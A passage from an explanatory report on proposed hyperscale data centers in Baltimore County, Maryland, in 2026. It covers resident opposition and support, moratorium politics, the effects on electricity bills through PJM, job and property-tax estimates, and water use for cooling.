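Danita Tolson of the Baltimore County NAACP, a civil rights organization, called the recommendations a great start but told WMAR-2 News that the county needed to do more research. "But we need to look at other spaces, not just minority communities," Tolson said. The draft's case-by-case review would give residents of those communities a way to oppose a project, but it would not direct data centers elsewhere.

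Reed Cahill, a resident who attended the July presentation, thought that developers intended to put many data centers in "already overburdened and underprivileged communities" but saw encouraging signs that the county might slow them down.

Council members talked more about timing than about the rules. On the day of the presentation, Councilman David Marks announced a plan to extend the moratorium by six months, saying "a lame-duck council probably shouldn't be rushing through it." Council Chair Mike Ertel, a Democrat from Towson, agreed that the incoming council should have more time. That council would have nine seats instead of seven, and The Banner had predicted in January that most of its members would be new. Pat Young wanted to see the board's final recommendations before taking a position on an extension, and Julian Jones, by then the Democratic nominee for county executive, declined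 to comment.

Marks later praised the study as "very comprehensive" but still opposed enacting its recommendations quickly, according to WMAR-2 News' *Baltimore County Council members propose longer pause on data centers*. By then, council members were proposing to extend the pause to December 2027. Kelly Schulz, who heads the Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, called that premature because the County Council did not have the report yet. Schulz wanted the County Council to answer residents' questions without a longer pause, and warned that the county could miss opportunities for growth.

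Some candidates for the new council wanted to go further than staff had. Seven of the nine Democratic nominees issued a joint statement on July 16 supporting a one-year extension. One of them, Shawn McIntosh, who was running in a northern district, called for a ban.

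## What did residents and supporters say?

The crowd at the Planning Board's hearing on September 3, 2026, opposed large data centers, but the short news summaries contain little about who spoke or what they asked for. Baltimore Fishbowl's three-sentence summary, based on a report by the local public radio station WYPR, does not name or count the speakers. CBS News wrote in a one-sentence summary that residents opposed data centers "in their communities."

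These summaries could describe two groups who want different things, and both were probably in the crowd. Residents who object to large data centers anywhere in the county want something close to a ban. Those who object to one in their own community might accept the draft report's rule keeping data centers at least 750 feet from homes.

Residents' arguments are easier to follow in accounts of the board's May 21 meeting, because reporters and organizers quoted several people there. The best evidence of reactions to the later draft report comes from people who attended the July 16 presentation and from a petition that uses the draft's figures.

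### The May 21 meeting

The May meeting began at 5 p.m. in the Jefferson Building in Towson, and it was standing room only. More than 50 people spoke, some of them online. CBS News reported that it was the third public hearing on data centers in the region that week, after meetings in Howard and Harford counties.

Clergy, students and environmental advocates rallied in the rain before the hearing. The next day, CCAN Action Fund published the organizers' press release, which included longer statements from four participants. The statements give a good idea of the organizers' concerns, but they are not a transcript of what the four told the board.

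Joshua Long, a Woodlawn resident and an organizer with the religious environmental group Interfaith Power & Light, appears in both the press release and the news coverage. The debate that night centered on the Woodlawn proposal, according to WMAR-2 News' *Neighbors push back on data centers at Baltimore County planning board meeting*.

### What opponents objected to

According to the May press release, Long worried that a data center would make "our energy bills even worse." Dustin Branch of CCAN Action Fund also complained of "skyrocketing utility bills." Neither explained how a data center would raise a neighbor's bill. Nicole Stine, who started the petition *Ban New Construction of Hyperscale AI data centers in Baltimore County*, gave two possible reasons: demand is rising while power plants close and new ones face delays, and BGE might charge all its customers higher fees to cover a data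 center's electricity use.

Stine took several figures from the draft report. One is that a hyperscale data center can use 2,502 kilowatt-hours of electricity per square foot in a year, about 44 times the 56.4 that a grocery store uses.

Opponents worried that data centers would use too much water and cause water pollution. According to the petition, a hyperscale data center uses about 500,000 gallons a day, nearly 16 times as much as the state's port authority, and 80% of that evaporates. Long was concerned about chemicals in local waterways, and Marie LaPorte of the Sierra Club's Greater Baltimore Group was concerned about "potential contamination."

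Residents and supporters mostly described noise, heat and air pollution as threats to health. Long feared that noise and "heat island effects," which make built-up areas hotter than their surroundings, would leave children fewer safe places to play outside. LaPorte expected air and noise pollution to harm residents and wildlife, and thought data centers would slow the move away from fossil fuels. WMAR-2 News reported that many speakers on May 21 asked the board to value people over profit.

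#### Race and income

Long told WMAR-2 News in May that Woodlawn was a Black, lower- and middle-class community and that "it's obvious they're putting them in areas where there could be more pollution." Branch said that homes in Black communities like Woodlawn are already worth 21% to 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere, and that development has repeatedly split up Historic East Towson, another Black community in the county.

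Stricter limits on noise or water would not fully answer this objection, because it is also about who has to live near data centers. Most Woodlawn residents are Black. In the county as a whole, about 29% of adults are Black, according to the census figures that UMBC Institute of Politics (2026) used for a poll.

One proposal is weak evidence that developers are targeting Black communities. Security Land & Development had owned the Woodlawn site for years, so it did not choose the neighborhood for a data center. The 2024 law is better evidence for Long's complaint because, whatever council members intended, it had an unequal effect, leaving Woodlawn open to data centers while excluding other parts of the county.

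Two people raised similar concerns in response to the draft report in July. Reed Cahill told WMAR-2 News that access to water was connected to environmental racism. Danita Tolson of the Baltimore County NAACP wanted the county to consider sites outside minority communities.

#### Jobs

Stine's petition lists 0.5 jobs per acre for data centers, compared with 13 for a warehouse and 17 for a factory, apparently also per acre. Stine multiplied 0.5 by eight acres, the average size of a hyperscale data center, and got four long-term jobs. According to the petition, most of the other jobs would end after about a year of construction.

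One skeptical resident at the May meeting said that data centers "would absolutely help our local economy" but questioned whether that was worth the new problems they would bring.

#### Distrust of the process

Some residents felt that companies had already made the important decisions. In May, Long objected to the "forced inevitability of AI" and wanted people to have a bigger say. In July, Cahill said data centers felt like "an inevitable tide of corporate interests and big tech."

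The industry's secrecy contributed to this. The newsletter thejoyofptap described the industry as often hidden behind non-disclosure agreements. Klareich, who proposed a partnership that would include residents, warned in an interview with the newsletter that an arrangement between only government and industry "becomes divorced from the public."

The county's decision to pause and study drew less hostility. State Delegate Sheila Ruth, who had helped hold the December 2025 meeting about the Woodlawn plan, thanked the county in May for slowing the "data center gold rush." She wanted communities to be able to comment early on any proposed data center.

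### A ban, stricter rules or more time

Many speakers on May 21 praised Harford County's effort to ban data centers, and one told the board that voters did not want them in Baltimore County. A speaker whom WMAR-2 News identified only as Novey said that people were "speaking out and standing up" across Maryland, and that decisions should center on those most directly affected.

Others asked for rules, which would matter only if the county allowed some data centers. Long did not oppose AI or technology as a whole, and a speaker at the rally said, "I am not anti-AI, anti-tech." Ruth asked the board to recommend "whether, where, and how" the county should build data centers, a request that allowed for a ban without demanding one.

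The table compares the main requests from May with the draft report. Its second column relies on accounts by The Banner and WMAR-2 News.

| Request in May | Draft report in July |
|---|---|
| Ban data centers | Regulate them |
| Allow them only in industrial zones | Allow them "primarily" in industrial areas |
| Involve residents early | Hold an additional public meeting before the concept plan |
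| Publish each data center's water and electricity use | Not mentioned in either account |
| Require 100% of energy to come from new renewable sources | Not mentioned in either account |

The draft came closest to what speakers wanted on location and early meetings. Public data on water and electricity would have been a fairly modest addition. Residents could have used it to check whether a data center was keeping its developer's promises. They might not be able to do that under an agreement between the developer and the county if the results stayed private.

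The renewable energy request was much more demanding. A 150-megawatt data center running at full capacity all year would use about 1.3 million megawatt-hours. The developer would have to arrange new wind, solar or other renewable projects to produce that much, probably outside the county. For some data centers, this could have nearly the same effect as a ban.

In the petition, Stine cited the draft's figures on jobs, power and water as reasons to keep hyperscale data centers out entirely. County staff had the same figures and recommended regulation instead. The figures alone do not show that a ban is necessary, because a county could reject projects that use too much water or provide too little in return and still allow others.

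A longer pause suited people with different views of the draft, including Tolson, who liked it but wanted more research, and Shawn McIntosh, the council candidate who wanted a ban. It would have kept new data centers out temporarily without requiring these people to agree on permanent rules.

### What supporters said

A minority of speakers in May thought the county could benefit from data centers. One wanted "sensible, taxpayer-focused rules" that would limit the harm and make the industry pay the costs. Many critics wanted something similar, but this speaker differed mainly in expecting such rules to work.

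Another supporter thought it "better that the county enjoys the benefits" if residents were going to suffer the costs anyway. The argument seems to be that residents would bear some of the costs even if the county banned data centers. For example, data centers elsewhere in the region might raise residents' electricity prices, and the county would get none of the tax revenue.

Klareich, who was far from an enthusiast, similarly said that a data center in Adamstown, in Frederick County, would affect energy costs and water across that whole county and could contribute to brownouts. But the supporter's argument is much weaker for noise or exhaust from generators, because a Woodlawn resident would avoid both if the data center went to another county.

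A third speaker said "these systems are designed to reduce demand on freshwater resources," apparently referring to cooling equipment, and added that the systems would still have to meet environmental standards. CBS News did not identify the speaker or report whether they supported data centers overall.

Organized supporters made their case mostly outside the board's meetings. In The BayNet, Griffin Benton of the Maryland Building Industry Association called data centers a way for counties to get "a quick shot of revenue" from property taxes. After the draft came out, Maryland Tech Council spokesperson Henry Fawell did not comment on the proposal to extend the pause but said the group would keep arguing that digital infrastructure helps the economy and communities.

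Early in 2026, labor unions had joined the Tech Council in asking for a shorter pause. Stine's argument that most of the jobs are temporary matters less to them, because electricians often move from one construction project to the next. A year of work on a large building is valuable even if only a few people work there afterward.

### Who organized the opposition

Three established groups took part in the May rally. Interfaith Power & Light works with hundreds of congregations in Maryland and the Washington area on saving energy and responding to climate change. It also has a program for religious communities that want to respond to data centers. CCAN Action Fund lobbies and campaigns on climate policy in Maryland, Virginia and Washington. The Sierra Club's Greater Baltimore Group covers Baltimore City, Baltimore County and Harford County.

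These groups had reasons to oppose particular data centers without opposing all of them. The same is true of a statewide coalition of 62 environmental and community groups, formed in 2025 and described in Nature Forward's *Marylanders for Data Center Reform*. The coalition wants the industry to use less energy, switch to renewable sources, and limit new fossil fuel power plants, but it also recognizes "the vital importance of data centers in our society."

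Stine's petition was more local and made a firmer demand. It directed supporters to a Facebook group called "Our Land. Our home. Baltimore County" and asked the County Council to ban new hyperscale AI data centers. Stine must have written at least part of the petition after the draft appeared in July, since it uses the draft's figures.

The petition had 558 verified signatures in early October 2026. A petition in neighboring Harford County, *Stop Data Centers in Harford County, MD*, had 5,793 signers by June, although Harford has less than a third as many residents. Opposition may have been stronger there, or the petition may have started earlier or been better publicized. Change.org, which hosts both petitions, helps check that signers are real people, but they may live outside the county.

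### What turnout shows about county opinion

One speaker exaggerated in telling the board in May that "the electorate is speaking tonight." Baltimore County has about 850,000 residents, so 50 speakers amount to one for every 17,000 people. The speakers had also chosen to come, and advocacy groups had encouraged some of them.

People who feel strongly are the most likely to attend a hearing. Someone who expects a data center near their home has more reason to spend an evening in Towson than someone who would pay slightly lower taxes, even if many more people would get the tax benefit. A 5 p.m. start also makes it harder for people with jobs or young children to attend in person, though the board let them speak online in May.

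The word "overflow" also gives little indication of the crowd's size. About 50 people filled the board's hearing room in July, so if the September hearing was in the same room, a crowd only a little larger would have overflowed it. Adding up attendance from different meetings could count many of the same people more than once.

Turnout shows that opposition was organized and persistent. About 100 people had come to the Woodlawn meeting in December 2025, and opponents were still filling rooms nine months later. Council members who wanted to allow large data centers could expect strong opposition. But public opposition does not always persuade a planning board. In Prince George's County, the board took no position on a proposal that could allow data centers in agricultural and residential areas, The Banner reported, although dozens of residents had urged it to oppose the proposal and its own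 staff had recommended against it.

A random poll would be a better guide to opinion across Baltimore County than the hearing. In April 2026, the UMBC Institute of Politics polled 602 adults in the county, with a margin of error of four percentage points. Interviewers called working phone numbers up to five times, which gave people who would never attend a hearing a chance to take part. The results it published on April 30 covered neighbors and local favorites, such as the Orioles and crab cakes, but not data centers.

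In a statewide poll, three in four respondents were concerned or very concerned about the impact of data centers, according to News From The States' *Poll* (2026). The largest group, 39%, worried most about electric bills, while 21% cited environmental impacts. More than half of respondents also worried that they or a family member would be unable to pay a utility bill.

Two lobbying and public affairs firms commissioned the poll, which surveyed 800 likely voters between July 27 and August 3. Baltimore County has about 14% of Maryland's population, so roughly 110 of the respondents would have lived there. That would give a margin of error of about nine points for the county, too large to detect a modest difference from the rest of the state. Respondents could also answer "concerned" without wanting a ban, as the supporter who asked for taxpayer-focused rules might well have done.

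In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, a national survey of more than 3,200 adults, 65% opposed a data center in their local area and fewer than one in five supported one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reported a 12-point rise since March 2026. Over the same period, Americans' expectations of AI's effects on the country barely changed. This fits with Long's position in May, since people can turn against a nearby data center without turning against AI.

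It would therefore be surprising if most Baltimore County residents wanted a large data center near them. It is less certain whether most wanted to keep data centers that size out of the entire county. Woodlawn is far from the farms in the north of the county, and a Woodlawn resident could oppose a data center next door but accept one in an industrial area 20 miles away.

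## Would residents pay more for power, and what would the county gain?

In the draft report, county staff found that data centers had already raised residents' energy bills and would keep doing so for at least three more years, WMAR-2 News reported. Baltimore County had only two small data centers in 2026, so nearly all of the increase must come from data centers elsewhere on the regional power grid. A large data center in the county would raise bills further. It could also bring in several million dollars a year in property tax, but few permanent jobs.

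### How much power a 150-megawatt data center would use

Data centers run day and night but seldom use all the power they reserve. If the proposed Woodlawn data center averaged 80% of its 150 megawatts, it would use about 1.05 million megawatt-hours a year (150 megawatts × 0.8 × 8,760 hours).

If an average BGE household uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the data center would use as much electricity as about 105,000 households. If the average is 12,000 kilowatt-hours, it would use as much as about 88,000 households. Baltimore County has about 850,000 residents, or roughly 340,000 households at 2.5 people each, so this one site would use as much electricity as a quarter to a third of the county's households.

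Opponents' main electricity figure also holds up against the industry's own numbers. The petition *Ban New Construction of Hyperscale AI data centers in Baltimore County* quotes the draft report's figure of 2,502 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year. *The Economic Impacts of Data Center Development in Prince George's County* (2025), by the Baltimore consulting firm Sage Policy Group, analyzes an 800,000-square-foot data center with a capacity of 300 megawatts. At 80% of capacity, it would use about 2,630 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year.

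### How data centers raise household bills

PJM Interconnection operates the power grid for Maryland, 12 other states and Washington, D.C. Much of what BGE's customers pay depends on supply and demand across that whole region. New data centers can raise bills in four ways:

1. They increase the demand for energy, so PJM has to call on more expensive power plants. The most expensive plant it needs at a given time generally sets the wholesale price for everyone.
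2. They increase the demand for capacity, which is a promise by a plant's owner to have power available when the grid needs it most. PJM buys capacity at auction, and the price rises when expected demand grows faster than supply.
3. They require new transmission lines, which carry power over long distances. PJM divides the cost among customers in different parts of the region.
4. They require local equipment, such as substations and the lines that connect them to a site. A utility normally recovers these costs through its delivery rates.

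The second item can be expensive even for a household that uses no more power than before. If the capacity price rises by $100 per megawatt per day, a household that needs 3 kilowatts when demand on the grid is highest would pay 0.003 × $100 × 365, or about $110, more a year, which is $9 a month. A 150-megawatt data center would also pay about $5.5 million more a year, but that money would go to power plant owners and would not reduce the household's bill.

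Because PJM buys capacity in advance, a data center can affect the price before it opens, and might do so even if it is never built. Developers sometimes request power for the same project in several places, which makes future demand look larger than it is. State Senator Katie Fry Hester told Inside Climate News (*Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development*) that a new state registry of data centers, which takes effect in January 2027, could expose this "phantom load." The registry should help with duplicate requests within Maryland, but a developer could still make another request in Virginia or Pennsylvania.

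Data centers are only part of the reason for high prices. *Energy supply shortfall, data center growth drive Maryland utility cost discussion* (Ceryanek, 2026) reports that a utility executive blamed the region's shrinking power supply. Closing a power plant and opening a data center both reduce the grid's spare power, so when they happen together, it is hard to tell how much each one raised prices.

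### How large the increase could be

PJM estimates that Maryland customers will pay about $4.3 billion in costs related to growing demand, The Banner reported. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents utility customers, expects them to pay another $2.8 billion for local transmission projects.

Maryland has a little over 6 million residents, so $4.3 billion is about $700 for each of them. Households would pay less than that directly, because businesses also buy electricity. The Banner does not give the period the estimate covers. If customers paid the total over ten years, for example, that would be about $70 per resident a year. Some of the growth in demand may also come from sources other than data centers.

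A third figure is the $1.6 billion in projected transmission costs driven by AI infrastructure. Maryland lawmakers asked federal regulators to block those costs in July 2026, according to Brown (2026) in *Maryland Lawmakers Urge Federal Regulators to Stop Shifting Data Center Costs*. The three figures may overlap, so adding them could count some costs twice.

Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act provides $100 million to lower customers' energy bills, according to Parks (2026), in *Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act subsidizes energy prices with $100 million*. That is about $16 per resident, and the subsidy does not address the causes of high prices.

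### What a county ban could prevent

A ban in Baltimore County would keep out the power demand and equipment that come with new local data centers, but it would not limit data centers elsewhere on the grid.

| Part of the bill | Regulator | What a county ban would avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and capacity | Federal | The added demand from data centers in the county |
| Transmission | Federal | Lines needed for data centers in the county |
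| Local delivery | Maryland Public Service Commission | Substations and local lines for data centers in the county |

If the 150-megawatt Woodlawn project were built in Virginia instead, county residents would face much the same pressure on energy and capacity prices. However, a large new user near Baltimore could make a local shortage worse, because the grid can carry only so much power into any one area.

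Krystal Oriadha, who chairs the Prince George's County Council, supports a full ban there but acknowledged this limit, telling Inside Climate News that "the grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in." She said Prince George's County residents were paying higher rates because of hyperscale data centers in neighboring jurisdictions.

A supporter told the Planning Board in May that the county might as well enjoy the benefits. That argument is reasonable for electricity prices but weaker for local equipment. If BGE built a substation mainly for the Woodlawn data center and charged all its customers for it, they would be paying for something they could have avoided. But BGE also serves places outside the county, so county residents could share the cost of equipment for a data center there too.

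Moratoriums could still help with regional costs if enough counties adopted them. David Lapp, head of the Office of People's Counsel, said they were useful because regulators had not finished writing the rules to protect households. A data center that arrives after those rules take effect may have to pay for more of what it needs.

### Who has to pay under Maryland's rules

In January 2026, all electricity customers shared the cost of expanding and maintaining the system, according to Route Fifty's *In 2026, more data center regulations could be coming in Maryland* (2026). Sharing the cost is sensible when growth is gradual and spread among thousands of homes and shops, but harder to defend when a single customer needs its own substation.

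Maryland had already started to change this. A 2025 law requires separate rate schedules (prices and terms of service) for very large users of electricity. The deadline for utilities such as BGE was September 1, 2026, two days before the county's hearing.

The law covers a data center only if it counts as a "large load customer," which depends on how much power it demands and how steadily it uses it. The law also exempts certain customers that expand by no more than 25 megawatts above their existing contracts. This exemption would be unlikely to help the Woodlawn developer, whose project would need 150 megawatts of new service. A 2026 bill proposed covering all data centers regardless of size and ending the exemption for them, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Large Load Customers* (2026).

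A separate rate schedule can protect households by charging a data center for the equipment it needs and requiring a minimum payment. Without that minimum, BGE could build enough equipment for 150 megawatts, and the data center could use only half of that or close after a few years. Other customers might then have to cover the remaining cost.

With well-designed rates, a data center could even lower other customers' delivery charges. BGE has many fixed costs, such as maintaining its existing lines, and a new customer that paid more than it added in costs would help cover them. The Woodlawn developer plans to donate five acres for a substation, which would help slightly. But the donation covers only the land, and Nature Forward notes that the site would need new infrastructure to connect it to the grid.

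State rules can address only part of residents' power costs. The Public Service Commission regulates local delivery costs and was still drafting its data center rules in the summer of 2026, Lapp said. Federal regulators oversee energy, capacity and transmission costs, and had ordered grid operators to propose reforms.

In June, Lapp's office also filed a complaint against PJM with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The office argued that PJM was improperly charging Maryland customers for transmission projects that data centers needed and that did not benefit those customers (Howland, 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*). A win would help county residents whether or not the county allowed data centers.

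The Banner reported that some developers volunteer to pay for transmission upgrades or provide their own power plants. TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company, received federal approval to buy the Morgantown power plant in Charles County for a planned data center complex. But buying an existing plant eases a shortage only if the new owner generates more power from it than before.

The county's draft would require developers to show that utilities have enough capacity, but it would not determine who pays for that capacity. A developer could meet the requirement with a new substation that BGE's other customers had paid for.

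### Permanent jobs

If the draft report's job figures, as the petition quotes them, are all per acre (0.5 for a data center, 13 for a warehouse and 17 for a factory), the 42-acre Woodlawn site would have:

| Use of the site | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|
| Data center | 21 |
| Warehouse | 546 |
| Factory | 714 |

The draft's estimate for data centers may be too low for a project this dense. Sage's 300-megawatt data center in Prince George's County would have about 100 workers on site, according to WTOP's *What's at stake as Prince George's County ponders data centers?* (2025). At that ratio, the Woodlawn project, with half the capacity, would have about 50. The Banner gives a general range of 100 to 200 permanent jobs. Even 200 jobs in Woodlawn would be fewer than five per acre, well below the figure for a warehouse.

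The Maryland Tech Council, the trade association that opposed the county's moratorium, gives a much larger number in *Data Centers Can Accelerate Maryland's Job Growth and Bridge State's Budget Gap*, which credits a typical 800,000-square-foot data center with nearly 500 permanent jobs. That total probably includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their wages. A warehouse or factory also supports jobs elsewhere, so comparing the 500 with the 546 in the table would be misleading.

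A better objection to the table is that nobody has proposed a factory in Woodlawn. The building there is vacant and employs almost no one. But allowing data centers could make it harder to attract other employers, because few manufacturers could pay as much for land. In Loudoun County, Virginia, land zoned for data centers costs $2 million to $3 million an acre, ten times the $200,000 to $300,000 for other land, according to slides published by the Central Pines Regional Council, a planning organization in North Carolina.

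### Construction jobs

Building a data center takes far more people than running one. Estimates for single projects in Maryland vary widely:

- In Mangum, Zorn and Arel (2020), in *Maryland Data Center Impact*, the estimate for one large data center in Baltimore County is 1,359 construction jobs.
- Sage's estimate for the project in Prince George's County is 4,800.
- Sage Policy Group's *The Economic & Fiscal Impact of a Data Center Development* (2026) has about 6,000 for an 880,000-square-foot data center in Calvert County, with $380 million in total pay and benefits. That is about $63,000 per job.

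Supporters of data centers backed most of the studies that produced these figures. WTOP reported that the Maryland Tech Council and three construction unions backed the Prince George's study. The tech council also hired Sage Policy Group for an earlier study, *The Economic Impact of a Data Center Development in Frederick County* (2023). The 2020 study is on the website of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies.

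This is a reason to look at how the consultants produced the estimates, though it does not make them wrong. For Prince George's County, Sage used IMPLAN, a standard economic model that traces spending through the economy. For example, a contractor pays an electrician, who spends some of the money at a restaurant. The model estimates how many jobs that spending supports, but not how many of the workers would otherwise have been unemployed.

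That matters because skilled construction workers are scarce. The Banner reported a national shortage of about 439,000, which could lead contractors to bring in workers from other states. They would rent rooms and buy meals in the county but take much of their pay home. If local electricians did the work, some might have to turn down other projects.

Another reason the Frederick study is a poor guide to Woodlawn is that it covers a site more than 50 times as large. That site, Quantum Frederick, is a 2,164-acre development expected to cost nearly $30 billion.

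### Property tax

Tax revenue is the strongest argument for data centers. They have valuable buildings and equipment to tax, and they need few county services. Loudoun County spends about 4 cents on services for every dollar of tax it collects from a data center, according to the Central Pines slides. The figure is about 25 cents for most businesses and about a dollar for homes.

Loudoun expected $895 million in property tax from data centers in its 2025 fiscal year, nearly as much as its projected operating budget of $940 million. Its real estate tax rate is about 25% lower than its neighbors'. Baltimore County could not expect anything similar from one project, since Loudoun has more than 200 data centers. Split among 200, the $895 million is about $4.5 million each.

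A precise estimate for Woodlawn would require the value of the building and its equipment, which the developer has not made public. Figures from Maryland give a rough range:

| Basis for the estimate | Tax per year | Per Baltimore County resident |
|---|---|---|
| What Howard County collected from an existing data center in 2025 | $552,176 | $0.65 |
| Mangum and colleagues' estimate for a large data center in Baltimore County | $5.6 million | $6.60 |
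| Half of Sage's estimate for Prince George's County | About $10 million | $12 |

Only the first row uses actual receipts, as reported in Howard County's *Council Bill 31-2026 Fiscal Analysis* (2026). The data center there may be much smaller than the Woodlawn proposal, so its tax bill mainly shows that an ordinary data center will not greatly change a county's budget.

The second row covers Baltimore County, but its figures date from 2020, before the AI boom made data centers larger and their equipment more expensive. Mangum and colleagues estimated that the county would spend only $193,000 a year on services for the data center and its employees.

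The third row halves Sage's estimate of about $20 million a year for a 300-megawatt data center. This assumes that taxable value rises in proportion to power and that Baltimore County taxes the property at similar rates. It also assumes that the owner keeps replacing its equipment, because computers lose value quickly.

All three figures somewhat overstate the county's gain, because the county can already tax the privately owned Woodlawn site. The gain is the data center's tax bill minus the tax the site would have brought in anyway, whether as a vacant building or as something else.

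Some residents also feared that a data center would lower the value of their homes, which would reduce the county's revenue from those homes. A 2025 George Mason University study found no evidence that data centers lowered home values in Northern Virginia, The Banner reported. But housing there is in high demand, so the result might not hold for a neighborhood like Woodlawn.

### State tax exemptions

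Maryland has exempted qualifying data center purchases from its sales and use tax since 2020. Data centers buy so much equipment that the exemption could cost the state a lot. At the 6% sales tax rate, a company that bought $1 billion of qualifying equipment would save $60 million. The Tech Council estimates that a typical data center generates $14 million a year in state taxes, so the state would need more than four years to recover that $60 million.

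Tax exemptions for data centers can grow expensive. Virginia's exemptions from the sales and use tax cost the state nearly $2 billion in the last fiscal year, according to an estimate by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that The Banner reported. Virginia would not have collected all of that money without the exemptions, because some companies might have built elsewhere. Still, Loudoun's revenue looks like a smaller gain for Virginia as a whole once the state's lost tax revenue is counted.

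On September 23, 2026, the day after the County Council extended its moratorium, Governor Wes Moore announced plans to work with state lawmakers to repeal Maryland's exemption, according to *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development* (Ramirez, 2026). The announcement did not itself end the exemption.

Repeal would bring the state more money from any data center that still came to Maryland. It could also make Baltimore County less attractive to developers, especially if the council adopted the draft's ban on county incentives.

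### Would the tax revenue make up for higher bills?

If the Woodlawn data center paid $10 million a year in property tax, the county would gain about $29 per household, or $2.45 a month. If it paid $5.6 million, the gain would be about $1.40 a month. In either case, households would lose money overall if the data center raised their average monthly electric bill by more than the county's monthly gain per household.

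The comparison should include only the increase in power costs caused by this data center, since residents would pay the increases caused by others either way. It would probably have little effect on energy and capacity prices, because 150 megawatts is a modest addition to a grid that serves 13 states. The cost of local equipment is a bigger risk, and it depends on the rates the Public Service Commission approves.

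Baltimore County would keep all the property tax from Woodlawn, while people in other counties and states would pay much of the increase in power prices. This gives each county a reason to accept data centers even if the region would be better off with fewer. If every county acted on that reason, higher bills could cancel out much of what they gained.

### The state's study of costs and benefits

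Maryland lawmakers ordered a statewide study that was meant to answer many of these questions. According to a summary by the Maryland General Assembly, it has three parts:

1. The Maryland Department of the Environment assesses the environmental effects.
2. The Maryland Energy Administration assesses how data centers will affect the need for energy infrastructure and the costs that customers pay.
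3. The University of Maryland's business school assesses jobs, as well as state and local revenue and spending.

The Department of Legislative Services, the legislature's research staff, combines these into a final report. It can ask other agencies for information, including the Public Service Commission and the department that assesses property for taxes. Their data on electricity costs and actual tax payments could be better than what the consultants' general models provide.

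Legislative analysts expected the environmental assessment to cost $250,000, the energy assessment up to $200,000 and the economic assessment $52,000. The economic assessment was the most relevant to the county's budget. Even with the least funding, it would be a valuable alternative to studies commissioned by the industry, particularly if the business school examined spending and lost tax revenue as closely as new jobs.

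The analysts assumed the three assessments would be ready by June 30, 2026. The final report was due on September 1, nearly seven weeks after Baltimore County staff presented their draft and two days before residents had to comment on it.

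## Would neighbors face water shortages, noise or dirty air?

Noise is the most likely of these three problems for people living near a large data center in Baltimore County. A single data center would use a small share of the public water supply, but it could add to the strain in a drought. Its effect on the air would depend mostly on the type of backup generators and how often they ran.

### Water and cooling

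An evaporative system, often called open-loop, cools a data center by evaporating water, usually in an outdoor tower. Evaporation absorbs a lot of heat, so the system needs relatively little electricity, but the operator has to keep replacing the water that escapes as vapor.

A closed-loop system circulates the same fluid between the servers and a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator. It can save most of the water, but the pumps, fans and compressors need more power. Some closed-loop systems also evaporate water outside the loop to remove heat, so a developer's promise of "closed-loop cooling" does not show how much water a site will use.

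Faith Klareich, who advised the county's working group, told thejoyofptap that closed-loop cooling systems have about 10% of the market or slightly more. Most data centers use open-loop or air cooling. Amazon had told Frederick County that at least one of its data centers there would use air cooling.

Klareich estimates that closed-loop cooling adds 10% to 15% to a site's energy use. If the proposed 150-megawatt data center in Woodlawn ran at 80% of capacity, that would add between 105,000 and 158,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough electricity for roughly 10,000 to 16,000 households.

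#### Checking the 500,000 gallons

WMAR-2 News reported the draft's figure as "more than 500,000 gallons" without saying over what period, but it is almost certainly per day. The petition for a ban, which takes several numbers from the draft, gives about 500,000 gallons a day, and the interviewer in thejoyofptap recalled a similar daily figure from Loudoun County's water utility. A yearly figure would mean less than 1,400 gallons a day, about what a handful of households use.

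The heat that a data center produces provides another check. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.55 kilowatt-hours of heat. The petition puts the share that evaporates at 80%, or 400,000 gallons a day, which would remove the heat from about 42 megawatts of computers and other equipment:

400,000 gallons × 2.55 kilowatt-hours ÷ 24 hours ≈ 42,500 kilowatts

At 80% of capacity, the Woodlawn data center would produce 120 megawatts of heat. If it relied entirely on evaporation for cooling, about 1.1 million gallons would evaporate each day, and the site would need a total of about 1.4 million gallons a day. The draft's figure is therefore believable for a hyperscale data center but could be far too low for this one on a hot day. In cold weather, outside air could do much of the cooling.

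Other Maryland figures are in the same range. Frederick County's *Data Center Workgroup Recommendations* reports that water-cooled data centers use hundreds of thousands of gallons of water a day. The county's rules on public facilities allowed 1.1 million gallons a day for the first phase of the Quantum Frederick campus, and anything above that would need state and regional approval.

#### Would the county run short?

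Baltimore City runs the public water system that serves the suburban part of the county, where about 765,000 people live. If homes and businesses there together use 100 gallons a day per resident, they need 76.5 million gallons a day.

| Data center | Gallons per day | Share of suburban use |
|---|---|---|
| The draft report's figure | 500,000 | 0.7% |
| Woodlawn, fully evaporative | 1.4 million | 1.8% |
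| Woodlawn, using 75% to 90% less water | 140,000 to 350,000 | 0.2% to 0.5% |

The shares would be smaller as a portion of the whole system's water, which also supplies the city. One data center would therefore be unlikely to leave the county short of water in a normal year, but ten might.

A system with plenty of water on average can still have trouble on the hottest days, when evaporative cooling needs the most water and residents are watering their lawns. The pipes near a site may also be too small. Before approving a data center, the county should ask how much water it would need on its day of highest use and what it would do under drought restrictions.

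Supplying data centers with reclaimed wastewater would spare drinking water, but someone would have to pay for separate pipes. Loudoun County has built such a system, and Klareich said that Frederick County had discussed doing the same.

The risk would be greater in the rural part of the county, where many homes depend on private wells. A data center pumping groundwater could lower the water level in nearby wells. The draft's proposal to keep data centers inside the Urban-Rural Demarcation Line would largely prevent this.

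#### Who limits water use

The Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) includes the state's water permit in the industry's checklist of approvals, but the permit would offer little protection in the suburbs. The Maryland Department of the Environment says a Woodlawn data center on public water might have no state limit of its own, because the utility's existing permit would cover it.

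Nature Forward's *Legislative Priorities* also notes that Maryland lawmakers had not specifically regulated data centers' water use. If that is still true, the draft's rule that developers minimize water use could be the main restriction on a suburban site, which makes the lack of a reported number in that rule more serious.

#### Wastewater and heat

Residents also feared that data centers would pollute local water. When cooling water evaporates, its minerals and treatment chemicals stay behind. If 80% evaporates, their concentration in the remaining water rises to about five times the original level. The operator has to drain this water regularly and replace it.

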